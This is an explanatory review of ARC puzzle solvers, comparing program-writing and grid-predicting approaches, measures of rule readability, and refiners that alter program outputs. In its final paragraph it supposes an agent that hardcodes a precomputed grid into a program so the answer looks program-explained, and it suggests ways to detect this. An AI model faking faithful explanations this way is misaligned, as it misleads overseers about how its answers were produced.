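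Machines of the time, by contrast, struggled to use the descriptions. Acquaviva and colleagues built a language with 103 operations and had a program synthesiser attempt 183 of the puzzles. It solved 18 from the demonstrations alone and 22 when it also had the descriptions, but at most one from the descriptions alone. These scores are out of date because language models have since become far better at turning English into code. The comparison still shows that a rule that people can follow can be very hard to translate into a solver's language.

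### Measures that stand in for readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also use measures a computer can calculate, the simplest of which is length. Ai and colleagues describe an early chess-learning system that limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on the idea that people can hold about seven things in short-term memory. But in the family-relations experiment, counting rules would have wrongly identified the longest version of great-grandparent as the hardest program.

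Ai and colleagues propose a measure that counts the work of applying a rule as well as its text. A variable costs 1, a constant costs as much as its number of characters, and a relation costs 1 plus the cost of whatever it contains. The cost of using a program $P$ on a question $q$ is then

$$\text{Cog}(P, q) = \sum_{t \in S(P,q)} C(t)$$

where $S(P,q)$ lists everything the program evaluates on the way to its answer and $C(t)$ is the cost of each item. For example, a noughts and crosses board has nine cells and costs 10. Finding one legal move on it costs 12 for the question, 21 for the board before and after the move, and 1 for the result, or 34 in total. A program that calls itself many times would have a high cost even if its text were short, which fits the students' trouble with ancestor.

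On ARC grids, this measure would overstate some difficulties for readers and understate others. A 10-by-10 grid would add 101 to the score each time it appeared, although a person can see three blue shapes on it at a glance. For simplicity, the measure also leaves out the work done inside basic operations. If `objects` were one of them, it would get the same score whether or not it joined cells at corners, even if the reader had guessed wrong about which it did.

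Reading time is another possible stand-in for understanding, though a slow reader may be confused or just careful. In the family-relations experiment, slower students tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so reading time accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores.

The most flexible substitute for a human reader is a language model. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, one model used another's explanation to predict that other model's answers, and a researcher could test thousands of ARC rules this way. But a language model may read Python more easily than most people do, remember a public puzzle from its training data, or follow a rule about colour numbers that a person looking at coloured squares would find bizarre. It will also read whatever the researcher gives it, unlike the 16 participants who never used Mayer and colleagues' program viewer. A sensible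 check would be to test people on some of the same rules and see whether they and the model make mistakes on the same ones.

### An experiment for ARC

None of these experiments showed readers an ARC solver's program or compared one with a neural model's stated rule. A direct test would show every participant a puzzle's demonstrations and a solver's answer. One group would also see the program that a symbolic solver ran, and another would see the rule that a neural model stated. Each solver would need its own control group, which would see the same material without the program or rule, because one solver might be easier to predict than the other even without an explanation.

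Readers would first predict the solver's output on new grids. The symbolic solver would have to keep the same program, and the researchers would run the neural model on the same grids. Some grids should produce different outputs under the intended rule and its likely alternatives. For example, suppose the intended rule selects the smallest object, but the solver's program selects the leftmost one. If the smallest object is always the leftmost, a reader who ignores the explanation and solves the puzzle will still predict the program's output perfectly.

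If a reader predicts badly, the researchers need to know whether the reader misunderstood the rule or the rule misdescribed the solver. Let $r(x)$ be the reader's answer on grid $x$, $e(x)$ the result of applying the rule exactly, and $f(x)$ what the solver does. Then they should report three rates:

$$\underbrace{P(r = e)}_{\text{comprehension}} \qquad \underbrace{P(e = f)}_{\text{fidelity}} \qquad \underbrace{P(r = f)}_{\text{prediction}}$$

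When a solver keeps and runs a program, the program's fidelity is 1, so readers who apply it correctly also predict the solver's output correctly. Suppose they do this 70% of the time. They might apply a neural model's English rule correctly 90% of the time, but if the model follows that rule on only 75% of grids, they would predict its output correctly about 68% of the time (assuming the two kinds of error are independent and seldom cancel out). The English rule would be easier to understand but no better for predicting the model's output.

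The second task would be to detect unintended rules. About half the rules should fit the demonstrations only by accident, such as "recolour the leftmost object". Readers would say whether each rule was the one the puzzle's author meant and, if not, describe a grid on which it would fail. The score has to count intended rules wrongly rejected as well as unintended rules caught, since a reader who rejected every rule would catch all the unintended ones. ConceptARC would be a good source of puzzles because their intended rules are fairly clear.

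The readers should include people who can't program, unlike the students in the 2018 experiments, and everyone should get the same practice with the solver's language. There would probably also need to be more readers than in most of the studies above. If each person made a single prediction, detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 350 people per group. Giving each person a dozen puzzles would reduce that number considerably, if the order varied from person to person.

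## What readable rules cost in puzzles solved

A readable rule is useful only if it solves the puzzle. If solvers that write programs miss many of the puzzles that direct grid predictors solve, users have to give up correct answers to get explanations. Published scores are a poor guide to this tradeoff because the solvers usually also differ in size, training and the amount of computation they use. Two experiments held some of these factors constant.

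### The same network with and without programs

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to write a Python program for each puzzle and another copy to output the answer grid.

To get enough training puzzles, the team wrote solutions to 100 ARC puzzles by hand and later added 60 more. Each solution included an English description, a program that turns an input grid into the right output, and a second program that makes new input grids. Language models then altered and recombined these to produce hundreds of thousands of new puzzles. Each new puzzle had a correct program for training one copy of the model and correct grids for training the other.

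For each test puzzle, the program writer produced 2,048 programs in the smaller experiments and 20,000 in the largest, and a computer discarded any that failed to reproduce the demonstrations. The grid predictor searched for the most probable grid. In some runs, it first trained a little more on the test puzzle's demonstrations (test-time training). The table shows the share of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation puzzles that each copy solved with two attempts.

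| Training puzzles | Programs | Grids | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, described by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| 100,000, described by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| About 400,000 from several sources | 38.00% | 29.125% | 47.875% |
| The same, with test-time training for grids | 38.00% | 39.25% | 54.375% |

Neither copy consistently solved more puzzles. Better training puzzles helped the program writer more, and test-time training let the grid predictor catch up. (The last two rows slightly favour the grid predictor, because it also trained on 100,000 examples that the program writer didn't get.) On average, the program writer solved almost as many puzzles as the grid predictor, but it took extra computing time because its score depended on trying thousands of programs per puzzle.

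The averages don't show how much the two copies differed in which puzzles they solved. With the training puzzles in the first row, Li and colleagues found that most of the puzzles one copy solved were not solved by the other. The scores imply that at most about 5% of the puzzles were solved by both. To check that this wasn't luck, the team trained many networks of each kind from different random starting points, and networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles.

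The overlap may have been larger in the last row, where both copies could have solved up to 23% of the puzzles, or about 60% of those the program writer solved. Li and colleagues note that with unlimited training the two kinds of network should in theory give the same answers. The difference between them may therefore have more to do with what networks of this size learn from limited data than with the puzzles.

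### Counting cells and judging shapes

Li and colleagues also ran both copies on ConceptARC to see which concepts each handled better. Programs worked better for counting, for example, while predicted grids worked better for judging whether a shape was more horizontal or vertical.

A judgement like that is awkward to express in code. Suppose horizontal shapes should turn red. For solid rectangles, the test `width > height` is enough. But take a bar 6 cells wide and 3 high, with a thin tail of 4 cells hanging from one end. The whole shape is 6 cells wide and 7 high, so it fails the test, although 18 of its 22 cells are in the bar and most people would probably call it horizontal. A programmer could write a better test, perhaps one that measures how far the cells spread in each direction, but it would be harder to read, and the solver would have to find it among a great many others.

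Programs have the advantage when a puzzle combines several ideas, because one step can work on the exact output of the step before. ConceptARC's puzzles each involve a single idea, so programs don't have this advantage there. Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why the grid predictor did so well on them.

A readable rule usually exists even for the puzzles that the program writer missed, since LeGris and colleagues had correct programs for most of the public puzzles. The hard part is finding such a program, which depends on how good the solver is.

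Li and colleagues propose writing programs whose basic operations are themselves neural networks. An operation called `looks_horizontal` could then handle the bar with a tail. This would probably solve more of the perceptual puzzles, but the programs would be harder to read, because an operation's name may not match what its network has learned.

Both copies beat people on the fifth of the puzzles that people solved least often, and did worse than people on the fifth they solved most often. Some rules are apparently simple in code but hard for a person to spot, and a program could be especially helpful for those puzzles.

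### New combinations of familiar steps

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) tested whether solvers could combine familiar operations in new ways. The 14 kinds of training puzzle used flips, shifts of one cell and recolouring everything green. The seven kinds of test puzzle combined these operations in ways that never occurred in training, such as flipping the grid horizontally, shifting it right and then flipping it vertically. Ouellette gave each solver ten puzzles of each kind and three minutes per puzzle.

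The program-writing solver, Ouellette's own GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time. A small network predicts the next instruction, then the solver runs it and feeds the result back into the network before the next prediction. The solver tries many sequences of instructions until one turns the demonstration inputs into the right outputs.

The main comparison was with Omni-ARC, a grid predictor that came second in the 2024 contest and relies on test-time training. Ouellette trained Omni-ARC's language model from scratch so that it couldn't draw on earlier training. Omni-ARC normally also trains on flipped and rotated copies of each puzzle, but Ouellette removed the kinds of copy that would have revealed the test combinations.

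| Solver | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| GridCoder 2 without the search | 10% |
| Omni-ARC, trained from scratch | 10% |
| Omni-ARC with its usual pretrained model and altered copies | 90% |
| The same, without test-time training | 50% |

In the second row, the network writes a program without search, taking the most probable instruction at each step and never trying an alternative. This version did no better than the grid predictor. GridCoder 2's advantage therefore came from trying many programs and checking each one, which requires rules that a computer can run. Because the program can be run, it is also a faithful explanation of the grid it produces.

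The 90% in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks because some of the test puzzles were no longer new. Flipping both grids of a "shift right" puzzle produces a "shift left" puzzle, which was one of the test kinds. The model's pretraining had probably also included similar operations. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Contest entrants can use pretrained models, though, so for practical purposes the grid predictor's 90% matters as much as its 10%.

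The experiment is also small, and Ouellette designed the winning solver and its language. That language has no operation for finding objects, so it can't express the rule "the smallest object turns red". Largely for this reason, it could express solutions to at most 18 of the 1,000 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and GridCoder 2 solved 15 of them. GridCoder 2's readable language therefore limits how many puzzles it can solve, however long it searches.

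Some of the solutions were shorter than Ouellette expected. In one puzzle, the solver's program shifted the cells right without clearing the left column, because that column was already black. Ouellette describes this program as more efficient, but it is also narrower, because it would leave a copy behind if a grid had a coloured cell in that column.

### From 2025 to December 2026

In 2025, both approaches did reasonably well on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, which predicts grids, scored about 45% and won first place in ARC Prize's paper awards. SOAR, in which a language model learns to write better programs from its own search attempts, scored up to 52% and won second place.

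ARC-AGI-2 was much harder, at least for program-writing systems small enough for the contest. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes working with Lewis Hemens for about three months, partly to extend SOAR to the newer puzzles. They ended with a score of 1.67%. The 2025 contest winner, NVARC, scored 24.03%, at a cost that Chollet and colleagues put at $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger describe NVARC as purely neural. On these figures, an entrant who insisted on a program for every answer would have given up most of the puzzles NVARC solved.

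Outside the contest, larger language models were already doing much better with programs. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq's open-source solver, which answers by writing and running Python programs, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize put the best verified commercial model at 37.6%. In February 2026, the AI-agent company Symbolica (2026) used the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 to compare models that only reasoned in words with the same models as agents that could run code.

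| Model | Reasoning in words | Agents running code | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 30% |

The gain in points shrinks as the models improve, but in each case the agents removed between a quarter and a third of the failures. Running code probably helped, but some of the gain may come from extra effort, since the agents could also split the work among sub-agents and explore several ideas at once. The gain also doesn't show that a program drew the submitted grids, because an agent can draw a grid itself and use code only to measure things or check its work.

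According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Commercial models, which don't have to run on the contest's limited hardware, score slightly higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

A score doesn't show whether the system wrote a program, predicted the grid, or did both. Faisal doesn't describe how the entries from Chen and Tufa Labs produce their grids, but both are open source, so anyone can look in the code for the step that produces the grids.

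Frieder describes a system that writes programs and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The comparison with Chen's 91.25% is only rough, because the contest ranks its winners on a separate private set of puzzles, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains. Still, a system built around programs can now come close to the best entries. A fully readable solver solves far fewer puzzles. AlexNot, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles.

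### When a refiner changes the grid

Frieder's system runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters that had to be heavily compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several agents independently write programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and then the refiner revises the candidate grids.

Suppose an agent writes the program "recolour the smallest object", which paints a 2-cell block red on a new 10-by-10 grid. The refiner detects that the block looks like part of a larger shape that another object partly covers, so it turns the block blue again and paints a different object, with 3 cells, red. The program is still a faithful explanation of the draft grid, but it doesn't explain the refiner's changes.

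Someone could print the program and the refiner's edits, which together would reproduce the submitted grid exactly. But "change these five cells" isn't a rule, and it would be useless on another grid. The refiner could also explain its edits in words, but nothing executes that explanation, so there would be no more reason to trust it than any other explanation from a language model.

If the refiner doesn't change the grid, the program still explains how the grid was produced, but not why the system submitted that grid instead of a different one from another agent's program. That choice depends partly on the refiner, which is a neural network.

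A developer could avoid the problem by letting the refiner edit only the programs and then rerunning them, so that every submitted grid is the output of a program. The system would probably solve fewer puzzles like the one with the thick bar and the thin tail, where the refiner might detect that a grid is wrong but be unable to write code that corrects it.

Developers could also keep the refiner and record what it does. Rerunning the saved program and comparing its output with the submitted grid would catch every change. A match does not quite prove that the refiner left the grid unchanged, because it might have redrawn the grid and arrived at the same result. Frieder's system already stores its agents' exact text for later training, and a similar log could show which answers the refiner had redrawn.

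Frieder attributes the system's score to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, so the 87.22% does not measure how well the programs would do without the refiner.

### Counting the answers that a program explains

For any system that mixes the two methods, let $s$ be the share of its answers that come unchanged from an executed program. Only that share has an explanation that is faithful by construction. If those answers are right with probability $a$ and the others with probability $r$, the system's accuracy is

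$$A = s\,a + (1-s)\,r$$

and the share of all puzzles that it solves with a faithful program is $s\,a$. Here is an example with invented figures for 100 puzzles.

| Where the submitted grid came from | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program, unchanged | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| A refiner that changed the program's grid | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 16 |

In this example $s$ is 0.7. The system scores 84%, but it solves only 63% of the puzzles with a program that explains the answer. Programs produced 75% of the right answers but only 44% of the wrong ones. Real systems may well show the same pattern, because they are likely to use a refiner on the harder puzzles. Developers would then be less likely to have a program for the wrong answers, where they most need one to learn from mistakes.

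The cost of readability is the number of puzzles the system would lose if it always submitted the program's grid. Let $u$ be the accuracy the programs would have had on the answers that the refiner changed. Then

$$\text{cost} = (1-s)(r-u)$$

If the programs would have got 6 of those 30 answers right, $u$ is 0.2 and the loss in accuracy is $0.3 \times (0.7 - 0.2) = 0.15$, or 15 percentage points. The loss would be negative if the refiner spoiled more grids than it repaired. A developer can measure it by saving each program's grid before the refiner changes it and scoring both versions.

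The combined system of Li and colleagues submits a program's output if any program fits the demonstrations, and otherwise submits the predicted grid. It scored 54.375%, while the program writer alone scored 38.00%, so requiring a program for every answer would have lowered the score by about 16 percentage points. If the combined system kept all the puzzles that the program writer had solved, about 70% of its right answers came from programs. Each grid comes unedited from one method or the other, so users can always tell which answers have a program.

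A high value of $s$ can still be misleading. An agent could work out a grid without a program, then write one that stores the grid and prints it. That program would count towards $s$ but explain nothing. Requiring the program to reproduce the demonstrations doesn't rule this out, because the agent can add a line that treats the test input as a special case. Reading the code would usually reveal this, as would running the program on a slightly altered test input, for example with one object moved by a cell, and checking whether the output changes as the rule requires.
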